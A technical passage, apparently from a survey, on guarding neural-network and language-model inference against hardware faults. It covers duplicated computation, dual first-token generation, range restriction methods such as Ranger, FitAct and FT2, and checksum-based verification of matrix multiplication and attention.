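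Networks have thousands of feature maps (26,560 in ResNet50), and most injected errors do not change the label, so ranking the maps by label changes takes a great many injections. The researchers therefore measured the change in the loss, which for a classifier is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In one example, an error lowers the probability of "car" from 83% to 58%. The label stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.18 to 0.54, which shows that the feature map is sensitive. Measuring the loss took about a third as many injections on average.

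The ranking was nearly the same for flipped bits in 8-bit integers, random 8-bit values and random floating-point values. But all three kept the wrong value within the normal range, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking holds for the enormous values that a flipped exponent bit can produce.

### Repeating only the doubtful cases

The follow-up study also tested rerunning the whole network, but only for images where the two highest-ranked labels had similar probabilities, because a small error is enough to reverse a close result. When the gap was below one percentage point, an injected error changed a correct label 11.9% of the time on average, compared with less than 1% over all images. Rerunning the close cases covered 90% of harmful errors with 17% more computation on average, and only 9% more in ResNet50.

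Combining these reruns with duplicated feature maps raised the coverage to 99.78% but required about 48% more arithmetic. On a small Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, duplicating the feature maps without the reruns added only 1.6% to the running time on the GPU and 7.7% on the CPU, because it used parts of the hardware that would otherwise have been idle.

The amount of extra computation depends on the images. If a camera delivers many unclear ones, the system may have to run almost everything twice. A deployed system also checks the probabilities only after any error has occurred, so an error that gives the wrong label a much higher probability than the others would not trigger a rerun. The tests used 8-bit integers, which limit the size of an error, so this may happen more often in floating-point networks.

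### Averaging two copies

Baek, Chen and colleagues, in *FT-DeepNets*, also duplicate part of a network, but they average the two copies instead of comparing them, so their method neither detects errors nor needs retries. They copied half the filters in object-detection networks and tested the result by setting random weights and activations to zero.

In a detector for thermal cameras, setting 1% of the weights and 1% of the activations to zero lowered the standard accuracy score for object detection, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.49 to 0.26. With half of the filters copied, the score recovered to 0.36 or 0.37, depending on how the copies were combined. One method averages the weights first and then runs the layer once. In a larger detector, this raised the time per image only from 31.39 to 32.02 milliseconds. The other method runs both copies and averages their feature maps, which took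 60.35 milliseconds.

Averaging two copies suits errors that produce zeros, which made up about half of the wrong values in the gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues. If one copy of a weight of 0.02 becomes zero, the average is 0.01. If one copy of an activation becomes 32,768, the average is still about 16,384, which is almost as harmful as the original error. Comparing the copies would detect both errors.

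### The first token of a language model

In 2026 Huang and colleagues applied duplication to a sensitive moment instead of a sensitive layer. A language model first fills its key-value cache while it processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. The calculation for the last prompt token then produces the first token of the answer. The method, dual first-token generation, adds three steps:

1. The model processes the last prompt token again, using the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens, and produces a second version of the first answer token.
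2. The software compares the two tokens.
3. If they match, the model continues with the answer. If they differ, the software discards the work and starts again.

A third version and a majority vote could correct the error without a restart.

When arithmetic errors were injected during prefill and the calculation of the first token, the method detected 82.20% of those that lowered accuracy. It increased the time until the first token appeared by 3.37%. The increase is small because the second pass handles one token, while a prompt can contain thousands. With a very short prompt, the relative increase would be larger.

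The method works because a transient error in one pass will not recur in the other, and because the first token is often the whole answer in a multiple-choice test and influences everything that follows in a longer text. The second pass also reruns every layer, including the output head, which Chai and colleagues found to be the weakest component.

The second pass reuses the key-value cache. If an error during prefill has corrupted a stored key or value, both passes read the same wrong context and can produce the same wrong token. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the missed errors to this. A wrong weight in memory or a permanent fault could also cause the same error in both passes.

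The coverage in real use may therefore be well below 82%. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, an arithmetic error during prefill lowered accuracy by 0.90 points on average over three models, and an error during the first token lowered it by 4.24 points. If a test puts equally many errors into both stages, errors in the first-token stage cause about 82% of the total loss, so a check that caught all of them and none from prefill would score about as well as the published result. In practice, random errors would occur far more often in prefill, which does about 99.9% of the arithmetic with a 1,000-token prompt.

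The rest of the answer also remains unprotected. On the HumanEval programming problems, an arithmetic error while the model generated the first token reduced average accuracy from 42.43% to 38.48%, but an error at a random later step reduced it only to 41.99%. An error in the first token thus lowered accuracy about nine times as much as a later one. However, a program can be hundreds of tokens long, so errors in the later tokens together probably cause more harm.

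Some later tokens are also much more sensitive than others. Huang and colleagues injected 100 errors at every fourth step of one answer to a maths problem. Accuracy stayed close to 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two. They suspect that such steps produce the numbers used in the calculation. Repeating only those steps would take little extra computation, but nobody yet has a reliable way to identify them in advance.

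The check also relies on the model always picking the highest-scoring token. If the model picks tokens partly at random, two correct passes can produce different tokens. The software would then have to use the same random numbers in both passes, or compare the scores instead of the tokens.

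## When does limiting a layer's values to a known range correct an error?

Range restriction records the lowest and highest values that a layer produces in fault-free runs and replaces any later value outside that range. This corrects most errors that make a value enormous, without repeating any computation. In image classifiers, it prevents nearly all wrong labels caused by faults and adds only a few percent to the running time. Language models need bounds on different layers, and good bounds are harder to find.

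### Why bounds stop most harmful errors

Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, a paper on protecting memory, calculated how far one flipped bit can move a bfloat16 number x:

| Flipped bit | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| any fraction bit | half the size of x |
| sign bit | twice the size of x |
| exponent bit, from 1 to 0 | the size of x |
| exponent bit, from 0 to 1 | about 2^128 times the size of x |

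Only a flip from 0 to 1 in the exponent can take a value far outside its normal range.

Chen and colleagues explain why making an error smaller is enough. Most operations in a network are monotone, so a larger input error produces an output error at least as large as a smaller one would. An error therefore usually has to start large to do much damage at the output. Clipping the faulty value to the normal range leaves it wrong, but the network can usually tolerate the remaining error.

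Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this on three image classifiers that use 32-bit floating-point numbers. They flipped one random bit per image, in a weight or an activation. At least 98.9% of the wrong labels occurred when a value was outside the bounds. When every value stayed within the bounds, the label was wrong at most twice in 10,000 runs.

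### Ranger

Chen and colleagues published their method, Ranger, in 2020. It prepares a finished network in four steps:

1. Run the network on about 20% of its training data and record the lowest and highest output of each activation function. For VGG16, the largest network they tested, this took about an hour.
2. After each activation function, insert an operation that replaces any value outside the bounds with the nearest bound.
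3. If a pooling or reshaping step follows, apply the same bounds to its output. Pooling selects or averages values and reshaping only rearranges them, so neither can produce a correct value outside the bounds.
4. Where the network joins the outputs of two activation functions, use the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds.

Their example shows why the third step matters. Suppose one ReLU never exceeds 10 in fault-free runs and the next never exceeds 1,000. The pooling step between them should output 2, but an error changes this to 1,026, and a convolution copies that number to all its outputs. If only the ReLUs are bounded, the second ReLU's bound lowers each copy to 1,000, which hardly helps. If the bound of 10 also applies to the pooling step, it lowers the 1,026 to 10 before the convolution can spread it.

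The researchers tested Ranger on six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car, all using 32-bit fixed-point numbers. They flipped one bit per run, anywhere except in the last layer. With Ranger, the share of runs that produced a wrong label fell from 14.92% to 0.44%. Ranger did not reduce any network's accuracy when there were no errors. However, the researchers injected errors for only ten inputs per network, all of which the network handled correctly without errors.

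For the steering networks, an output counted as wrong if its angle was off by more than a set threshold, and the rates given here are averages over thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees. Ranger reduced wrong outputs from 24.98% to 0.49% in a network from Comma.ai, but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in Nvidia's Dave. Dave calculates the angle with an arctangent, which can turn a small error into a large change of direction.

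Tighter bounds give more protection but also cut off correct values. Chen and colleagues retrained the steering model Dave to output degrees directly, then lowered each bound from the highest recorded value to the 99.9th percentile. In runs with an error, the share of deviations above 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. In runs without errors, the average steering error rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

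Ranger increased the number of arithmetic operations by an average of 0.53% across the eight networks, but the measured time per input rose by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. Comparing a number with two bounds takes little arithmetic, but the GPU still has to read and write every activation.

### Clipping to the bound or to zero

*FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019) proposes replacing an out-of-range value with zero instead of the bound. Suppose the upper bound is T and the correct value x lies between 0 and T. Clipping to the bound leaves an error of T − x, and clipping to zero leaves an error of x. Zero is closer to the correct value when x is less than half of T, as most activations are. But if a value exceeds T because the input is unusual and no error has occurred, the bound is always closer.

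Geissler and colleagues compared clipping to the bound with clipping to zero on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. Both worked well for errors in activations, except that clipping to the bound was weaker in AlexNet. For errors in weights, clipping to zero was much better. With ten wrong weights, the unprotected networks mislabelled at least half of the images, and clipping to zero reduced this to about 1% or less. A wrong weight can make the values in a whole feature map too large. Clipping to the bound then leaves the map full of maximum values, while clipping to zero removes them, and the network can usually still label the image correctly.

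Chen and colleagues had rejected clipping to zero after a trial in which VGG16 gave wrong outputs for three of five inputs. Five inputs is a very small sample. Geissler and colleagues used 1,000 images, and they had also checked that no value crossed a bound in fault-free runs, so clipping to zero could not damage correct values in their test.

In tests on traffic-camera images, range restriction reduced dangerous confusions, such as mistaking a pedestrian for background, about as much as harmless ones, such as mistaking one vehicle for another.

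### One bound per layer or one per neuron

The best bound for a layer can be lower than the highest value the layer produces in fault-free runs. Hoang and colleagues searched for the best bound in each layer by injecting errors at several rates and comparing the resulting accuracy, and it was always below the highest recorded value. They then flipped five in every ten million bits of the weights. AlexNet's accuracy was 69.36% with the tuned bounds and 51.16% without protection, compared with 72.8% without errors. The tuned bounds raised VGG-16's accuracy by 69 percentage points.

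Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *FitAct*, went further and gave every neuron (each position in a layer's output) its own bound. The highest normal value varies widely between neurons, so a bound that suits the most active neuron lets large errors through in the others. FitAct starts with each neuron's highest recorded value and then trains only the bounds, leaving the weights as they are. Training minimises

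ordinary loss + (ζ/N) × Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the bound of neuron i, N is the number of neurons and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the bounds down, and the ordinary loss rises if they begin to cut off useful values.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with three flipped bits per million in the stored parameters. The method that uses a single bound per layer is from Hoang and colleagues.

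| Network | No errors | One bound per layer | One bound per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 95.03% | 52.47% | 84.81% |
| VGG16 | 93.57% | 61.63% | 90.28% |

Ranger gave almost no protection at this error rate. FitAct increased running time by 4.5% to 11.1% and memory use by 0.6% to 5.4%, and training the bounds took 1 to 21 minutes.

Three flipped bits per million is a very high rate. A network with ten million 32-bit weights would have about 960 flipped bits at once, which suggests failing memory rather than a single particle strike. Tests by Chen and colleagues and by Geissler and colleagues suggest that one bound per layer is enough for isolated soft errors in an image classifier.

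### Why the method transfers badly to transformers

Ranger places its bounds after activation functions, but most of the large matrices in a transformer have no activation function directly after them. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds bounds to the linear layers (plain matrix multiplications) in the attention half of object-detection transformers, and replaces out-of-range values, infinities and NaNs with zero. In the model DINO-DETR, errors in activations had changed the detections in up to about 6% of images, and Global Clipper reduced this to nearly zero. It worked less well in a related model, Lite-DETR, where the researchers had to combine clipping to zero after activation functions with clipping to the bound in the linear layers. This reduced faulty detections from 4.5% to 0.5%.

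*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* introduced a similar method, MaxiMals, for transformers that process images. Its design draws on simulated errors and more than 70 hours of neutron-beam experiments. MaxiMals corrected 90.7% of critical failures and added at least 5.61% to the running time.

Sun and colleagues rebuilt Ranger, Global Clipper and MaxiMals and tried them on seven language models. On average, an injected error still led to a wrong answer in 2.83% of runs with Ranger, 2.61% with Global Clipper and 0.81% with MaxiMals. All three methods leave some sensitive layers without bounds. But adding the missing layers does not solve every problem, because language models differ from image networks in several other ways:

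- **Some normal values are very large.** In Vicuna-7B, most outputs of a down projection are close to zero, but a few are in the thousands even without errors. Setting those to zero would damage a correct calculation. A bound high enough to keep them is also a weak one. With a bound of 2,000 in float16, any value smaller than about 0.03 stays within the range even if its top exponent bit flips.
- **NaN needs its own check.** Every comparison with NaN comes out false, so a test for values above or below a bound does not find it.
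- **Bounds depend on the text.** Sun and colleagues protected OPT-6.7B on a set of reading questions with bounds from other kinds of text, such as programming problems and tweets. Without any errors, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09% to 1.81%.
- **Profiling is slow.** Recording bounds on 20% of the training data for a task took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on one A100 GPU, and up to 36.7 hours on the newer H100.

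The loss from badly fitting bounds affects every answer, while the benefit comes only in runs where the hardware makes an error. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, one flipped bit made an unprotected model's answer wrong in 0.92% to 3.03% of runs. Even if bounds prevented all of those failures, they would make up for a 1.09% loss in normal use only if more than a third of all runs contained an error.

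### Taking the bounds from the first token

FT2, the method that Sun and colleagues developed, avoids profiling by measuring new bounds for each answer:

1. Before the model runs, FT2 selects the sensitive layers using the rule described earlier, that no scaling or activation function comes before the next matrix.
2. While the model processes the prompt and produces the first token, FT2 records the lowest and highest output of each selected layer. It replaces NaNs with zero but cannot yet recognise other errors.
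3. It doubles the bounds.
4. For every later token, it clips out-of-range values to the bound and replaces NaNs with zero.

The model processes the whole prompt before it produces the first token, so the method can take its bounds from the same text that the model uses for the rest of its answer. One prompt is still a small sample, and without scaling, the bounds cut off so many normal values that Qwen2-7B made more mistakes than with no protection. Multiplying the bounds by 1.25 was enough to reverse this, and larger factors up to 2.5 also worked.

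Sun and colleagues tested FT2 on seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion weights, using two sets of reading questions and one of maths problems. They injected one flipped bit, two flipped bits or one flipped exponent bit into the result of a matrix multiplication. FT2 reduced silent data corruption by 92.92% on average, leaving wrong answers in 0.25% of runs. Using bounds from slow offline profiling was only slightly better, at 0.204%. In the worst case, OPT-2.7B with flipped exponent bits, FT2 reduced wrong answers from 9.79% to 0.27%.

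FT2 added 3.42% to the running time on average and 8.91% at most. It stores two numbers per protected layer, at most 512 bytes in total. The overhead is low partly because FT2 combines the range check and the NaN check into one GPU operation, which took fewer than 20 lines of new code.

### The dispute over the first token

FT2 has no bounds while the model produces the first token, so a large error at that point passes through and can also inflate the bounds for the rest of the answer. Sun and colleagues give three reasons for considering this risk negligible.

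They point out that generating the first token took only 0.59% to 8.33% of the running time, so few errors should occur during that period. This argument is weak for arithmetic errors. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 60-token answer, the model does about 94% of its arithmetic before the first token appears, because it processes all the prompt tokens at once.

Their experiments are better evidence. When they injected errors into OPT-6.7B only while the model generated the first token, and replaced any NaNs, the answer was wrong in at most 0.41% of runs. With errors injected at any time and no protection, it was wrong in 2.62% to 8.56% of runs, depending on the type of error.

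They also argue that an error inflates the bounds of mainly one layer, and only for one answer. The inflated bounds could let a second error through only if it struck the same layer during the same answer. This argument is convincing for soft errors, which are rare, but a defective chip can make the same error repeatedly.

Huang and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the first token. They injected one arithmetic error into each unprotected run and measured accuracy. The table shows averages over three models. "Prompt" means prefill, excluding the calculation for the last prompt token.

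| Task | No error | Prompt | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (multiple choice) | 76.31% | 75.73% | 73.41% | 76.22% |
| PIQA (multiple choice) | 77.58% | 76.61% | 74.32% | 77.47% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 61.22% | 60.39% | 59.97% | 60.47% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 23.33% | 22.26% | 21.75% | 22.08% |
| MBPP (programming) | 36.42% | 35.19% | 34.59% | 36.17% |

An error in the first token does far more harm than a later one in the multiple-choice tasks, but only somewhat more in the maths tasks. Programming lies in between, although later errors there probably do more harm than the table shows, because some of those counted occurred after the model had finished the program.

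The two groups' results are compatible. Sun and colleagues judged written answers by their meaning, so an answer could be correct even if its first word was wrong, which is impossible in a multiple-choice test. They also counted the whole prompt as part of the first-token stage, so many of their errors probably affected earlier prompt tokens.

FT2 therefore suits models that write answers of at least a sentence or two. A model that only chooses an option, answers yes or no, or sorts a message into a category finishes before FT2 has any bounds. It could instead use bounds recorded in advance, which is more practical here because the inputs tend to be similar, or compute the first token twice.

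### Running one sensitive layer in 8-bit integers

A number format can limit errors without any explicit check. Integers have no exponent, so a flipped bit adds or subtracts a fixed amount instead of multiplying the value, and no integer is NaN. Huang and colleagues used this property to protect the down projections of Phi-3.5-mini. They converted the inputs and weights of these layers to 8-bit integers (int8), multiplied them, and converted the results back to float16. The rest of the model stayed in float16.

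The limit is fairly loose. Hardware usually adds int8 products in 32-bit integers, as Ko and colleagues note. A down projection in Phi adds 8,192 products, each at most 127 × 127, so the largest possible sum is about 132 million. Flipping the top bit of a 32-bit integer changes it by about 2.1 billion, or 16 times that maximum. In float16, the corresponding flip can multiply a value by 65,536.

Huang and colleagues injected arithmetic errors during the first token, with these results:

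| Test | Down projections | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | float16 | 85.20% | 81.76% |
| ARC | int8 | 84.39% | 83.01% |
| BoolQ | float16 | 84.00% | 79.35% |
| BoolQ | int8 | 82.93% | 81.74% |

Int8 more than halves the damage from an error but makes the model slightly less accurate when there is no error. On ARC, it lowers accuracy by 0.81 points in runs without errors and raises it by 1.25 points in runs with one. It therefore improves average accuracy only if more than 39% of runs contain such an error. On BoolQ the threshold is 31%. Real error rates are far lower, so int8 is a poor choice if its only purpose is protection. Huang and colleagues suggest that better conversion methods could reduce the loss of accuracy. If a model already runs in int8 to save time or memory, it gets the protection with no further loss.

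### Errors within the range and in the last layer

Range restriction can't detect a wrong value that falls within the allowed range. Geissler and colleagues found that this matters little in image classifiers if the errors are random bit flips. It matters more if the output is a quantity, such as a steering angle, because a moderate error inside the network can make the output moderately wrong.

Range restriction does not correct wrong values that fall within a layer's normal range. This limitation matters more for defective chips, which often produced zeros in the simulations by Tung and colleagues, because zero is within the normal range of almost every layer. The high success rates of range restriction come mostly from experiments with random bit flips, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work on a chip with a permanent defect.

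Limiting values in the last layer may not correct an error, because even a value within the normal range can change the answer. Suppose the correct label has a score of 12 and scores normally go up to 30. An error that raises another label's score from 2 to 20 stays within the range and changes the answer. If the error raises the score to 30,000, clipping lowers it to 30, which is still higher than 12. Chen and colleagues confirmed in their experiments that restricting the last layer did not help. They suggest duplicating this layer instead, which in VGG16 holds only 0.0047% of the values that an error could corrupt.

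The output head, the last layer of a language model, is larger, but in Llama 2 7B it has only about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Computing it twice would therefore add about 2% to the arithmetic for each new token. Sun and colleagues injected errors only into the transformer blocks, so FT2's 92.92% does not include errors in the output head, which Chai and colleagues found to be the weakest component.

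## How do checksums verify a layer's matrix multiplication?

A checksum verifies a matrix multiplication by adding up its results in two ways and comparing the totals. It can detect wrong values inside a layer's normal range, which range restriction misses, and it needs far less arithmetic than computing the layer twice. In floating-point arithmetic, however, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even without an error, so the check has to ignore small differences. In most published measurements on language models, the check adds between 5% and 15% to the running time.

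### The check for C = AB

Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced the method in 1984 as algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT). Let A hold a layer's inputs in M rows and K columns, let B hold its weights in K rows and N columns, and let C = AB. The sum of all entries of C is

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢₖbₖⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ aᵢₖ)(Σⱼ bₖⱼ).

The last expression multiplies each column sum of A by the matching row sum of B and adds the products. It does not use C, so an error in C changes only the first expression.

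Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], so that C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and the row sums of B are 11 and 15. The predicted total is 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, and the entries of C also add up to 134. If a flipped bit turns 43 into 59, the entries add up to 150, which is 16 too high.

The total shows that something is wrong but not where. Separate sums for each row and column locate the entry:

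| | Predicted sum | Sum with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93 | 109 |
| Column 1 | 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 | 78 |
| Column 2 | 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72 | 72 |

Row 2 and column 1 are both 16 too high. Subtracting 16 from the entry where they cross restores 43 without repeating the multiplication.

*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a variant that needs only row sums. It adds a second sum for each row that weights each entry by its column number. In row 2 this weighted sum should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but with the error it is 159. Dividing the change in the weighted sum by the change in the ordinary sum gives 16/16 = 1, so the error is in column 1. The same error in column 2 would give 32/16 = 2.

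Both ways of locating an error assume there is only one, or at most one per row. Two errors in the same row can cancel, leaving the row's sum unchanged, or they can point to the wrong column. Recomputing the layer is the safer response to an alarm.

Checksums can detect permanent faults that duplication may miss, because the predicted sum uses different numbers from the original calculation and a fault is unlikely to change both results by the same amount. If engineers compute the row sums of the weights in advance, the check can also detect a weight that has since changed in memory. It cannot detect an input that was already wrong when it reached the layer, because both calculations use that input.

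### Rounding and the tolerance

The order of additions affects a floating-point sum. In bfloat16, numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 256 + 2 = 258. The two sides of a checksum add the same products in different orders, so they rarely match exactly.

Rounding can make the checksums differ even when no error has occurred, so the check raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds a tolerance. Setting the tolerance too low causes false alarms, each of which leads to a needless repeat of the computation, while setting it too high lets real errors through.

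A traditional formula bases the tolerance on K × u, where u is the relative rounding error of one operation. It is valid only if K × u is at most 0.01. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) points out that for K = 4,096, a common width in language models, K × u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16, so the formula gives no usable tolerance for bfloat16.

Khosla measured the rounding differences instead. The measurements covered 20,000 error-free multiplications of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a GPU, with about 80 million row sums. From their distribution Khosla extrapolated a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications, and then flipped single bits in the results:

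| Flipped bit in bfloat16 | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| upper four exponent bits | 83% |
| lower four exponent bits | 69% |
| sign bit | 78% |
| upper four fraction bits | 5% |
| lower three fraction bits | 0% |

The check detected 76% of the errors across all exponent bits, below the 90% target Khosla had set before the experiment.

These figures also allow an estimate of how often a checksum detects an output that wrongly becomes zero, an error that range restriction rarely detects. Zeroing an output changes it by its own size, half as much as a sign flip does. If outputs follow a bell curve, a checksum with Khosla's tolerance would detect somewhat more than half of the cases in which a single output becomes zero.

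The details of the check make a large difference:

- **Rows or one total.** An earlier version of Khosla's check compared only the grand total and detected none of 1,800 sign and fraction errors. A total over 16.8 million entries also contains the rounding errors of all of them, which can hide one wrong entry.
- **The width of a row.** In a test by Gao and colleagues with K fixed at 4,096, detection of flips in the third-lowest exponent bit fell from 40% to 0% when the output grew from 256 to 4,096 columns. A wider row puts more outputs, and more rounding errors, into each sum, so checking a wide matrix in smaller blocks should help. Khosla kept the output at 4,096 columns, varied K from 512 to 8,192 and found no trend in detection.
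- **Before or after the final rounding.** Chips usually add bfloat16 products in 32-bit precision and round only the finished result. Gao and colleagues calculate that a check built into the multiplication, before this rounding, can use a tolerance about 1,000 times finer.
- **Infinity and NaN.** The software has to count these as alarms explicitly. Khosla's analysis at first treated them as passes, which understated detection by up to 14 percentage points.

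Gao and colleagues calculate a tolerance for each row from the mean, largest and smallest values in the matrices. In bfloat16, this tolerance was still 48 to 158 times the actual rounding difference. The check raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration and detected every flip in the top four exponent bits. For the lowest exponent bit, detection ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the data.

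### How much the small errors matter

Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, compared this checksum with a much simpler test. Every entry of C is a sum of products over a row of A and a column of B, and its size can't exceed

√(sum of squares in the row) × √(sum of squares in the column).

The test computes this bound for the largest row and the largest column and raises an alarm if any output exceeds it. This is range restriction, but it needs no profiling because it calculates the bound from the current inputs and weights.

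The researchers flipped between 1 and 256 bits in the outputs of linear layers in four language models with seven to eight billion weights. The simple bound detected 99% as many errors as the checksum, and neither method caused a false alarm. So a checksum with a cautious bfloat16 tolerance detects little more than a loose range check, at least for random bit flips. The result might be different for a chip that produces zeros, which the simple bound never detects.

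The exception was the router in a mixture-of-experts model, where the simple bound detected only 55% as many errors. Even small errors can change which experts the router picks, so a checksum is better there.

Evidence from real defects is less encouraging. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) tested checksums on production machines known to give wrong results, running the check in 32-bit arithmetic on the output projection of the attention half. The check raised frequent alarms on only one machine, out of 15 by Khosla's count, and few or none on the others. The errors may have been too small or too rare to catch, or may have occurred outside matrix multiplication. The manufacturer's tests could also have removed most chips with faulty matrix units before they reached the data centre. The machines' errors in normal bfloat16 training did not follow the same pattern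 as the alarms, so the 32-bit test may not have triggered the same defects.

Good evidence supports using checksums to protect matrix multiplication against large random errors, but a machine that passes the check may still be defective.

### How the cost depends on the shape

Computing C takes M × K × N multiplications. The cost of the prediction depends on which matrix the check adds up first.

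| Method | Extra multiplications | Share of the original work |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the input rows, then multiply by the weights | K × N | 1/M |
| Add up each row of weights in advance, then multiply the inputs by these sums | M × K | 1/N |

Both methods also have to add up the M × N outputs, but additions without multiplications are cheap by comparison.

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first method adds only 0.1% to the number of multiplications. But when a language model generates text for one user, it processes one token at a time, so M = 1. The sum of the input rows is then just the single input row, and multiplying it by the weights repeats the entire computation, as duplication does.

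The second method adds one dot product per token. In Llama 2 7B, the down projection takes about 45 million multiplications. Multiplying its 11,008 inputs by the stored weight sums takes another 11,008, or 0.02% more. The sums take up as much space as one extra column of weights. They stay valid until the weights change, so they need to be computed only once for a finished model, but after every update during training.

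Checksums increase running time by a much larger percentage than they increase arithmetic, mostly because of the time spent moving data. Altenbernd and colleagues built checksums into the matrix multiplications of three Qwen2.5 models, which increased running time by 6% to 13%, excluding the time to calculate tolerances. Calculating tolerances with their simple bound took less than 5%. On Huawei's Ascend chips, the complete method of Gao and colleagues added 11.98% on average to the time of a matrix multiplication.

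### Arithmetic intensity and the choice of check

A layer's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte it moves to or from memory. The corresponding ratio for a GPU is its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. If the layer's intensity is lower than the GPU's ratio, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data, so extra calculations on data already loaded can add almost no time. If the intensity is higher, the arithmetic units are the bottleneck, and every extra operation adds time.

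Nvidia's T4 can perform 65 trillion 16-bit operations and move 320 billion bytes per second, a ratio of 203 operations per byte, according to *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021). On high-definition images, the layers of ResNet-50 range from 1 to 511 operations per byte. Some layers therefore leave most of the arithmetic units idle, while others keep them all busy.

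They use two kinds of check:

- **A whole-matrix check** computes one set of sums for the entire layer. It needs very little arithmetic, especially with weight sums prepared in advance, but it has to store and load partial sums and start a separate GPU program to compare them.
- **A per-thread check** works on the small block of C that one GPU thread computes. Each thread adds up the weights it has already loaded, multiplies its inputs by these sums and compares the result with its own block. Many threads repeat the same additions, but none of them needs extra data from memory.

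The per-thread check had up to 6.5 times less running-time overhead on square matrices with an intensity below 203, while the whole-matrix check had up to 14 times less on those above 203. Kosaian and Rashmi therefore time both versions of every layer before deployment and keep the faster one.

This reduced the overhead by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3 across 14 networks, compared with using whole-matrix checks everywhere. In a small network that filters video frames, the overhead fell from 17% to 4.6%, and in the much larger Wide-ResNet-50 from 5.3% to 3.5%. They also tried repeating each thread's multiplications. Keeping a second set of results used up too much of the GPU's fast local storage, and a version that avoided this was still slower than checksums.

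The tests covered image classifiers and recommendation models, but the same reasoning applies to language models. For the down projection of Llama 2 7B in a 16-bit format, the arithmetic intensity is about 750 with a 1,000-token prompt and about 1 with a single token. On a T4, the whole-matrix check should suit the prompt and the per-thread check should suit the tokens that follow, so the best check can change within one answer.

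### Attention and softmax

The matrix products inside attention are harder to check than the projections around it. Softmax comes between the two products and turns a row of scores s₁, s₂, … into the weights e^(sᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(sⱼ). The sum of the scores' exponentials is not the exponential of the scores' sum, so an ordinary checksum can't be carried through softmax. Modern GPU programs such as FlashAttention also combine all the steps and never write the scores to main memory, where a separate check could read them. Altenbernd and colleagues left these products unprotected for that reason.

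Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FT-Transformer*, wrote a combined attention program with its own checks. It treats each step differently:

1. **Scores.** The program adds groups of key vectors together and multiplies each query by the result, which predicts the sum of the corresponding scores.
2. **Exponentials.** Exponentials turn sums into products, since e^(a + b) = e^a × e^b. The program takes the exponential of the predicted sum and compares it with the product of the computed exponentials. One check thus covers both the scores and the exponentials.
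3. **The denominator.** Softmax first subtracts the largest score in the row, so the largest exponential is 1 and the others lie between 0 and 1. For n tokens, their sum must lie between 1 and n. The program uses a somewhat tighter lower limit and replaces a sum outside the range with an approximation.
4. **The weighted values.** The last product is linear, and so is the division by the denominator, so an ordinary checksum covers both.

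A range check is enough for the denominator because an error there multiplies all the weights in a row by the same factor. The model still attends mostly to the right tokens, although the result has the wrong magnitude. Finding the largest score needs no check because an error there affects the numerator and denominator equally and cancels out unless a value overflows.

The product in step 2 looks like a weak point. If several scores are far below the maximum, their exponentials multiply to almost zero, and the product can stay almost zero even when one of them is badly wrong.

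On an A100 GPU, the protection added an average of 13.9% to the running time of attention. Much of the reduction in overhead came from protecting softmax with range restriction instead of duplication. For attention 1,024 numbers wide, range restriction added 14.3% and duplication 62.5%, while at a width of 4,096 they added 13.6% and 30.6%. The overhead for a whole model is lower because attention is only part of it. Dai and colleagues estimated that detection would add an average of 4.7% in four small transformers, including GPT-2. Correcting one error in every attention calculation would add 9.1%.

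The tolerance was hard to set. For the matrix products, values below 0.4 caused false alarms and values above 0.5 missed real errors, so it was set to 0.48. The softmax check detected 97.2% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. If real errors are rare, nearly all of its alarms would be false, and each recalculation they trigger takes time.

*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents a check for chips that run FlashAttention in hardware. The check appends the sum of each value vector's entries to that vector. The hardware processes this sum like any other entry, and at the end the result should equal the sum of the other output entries.

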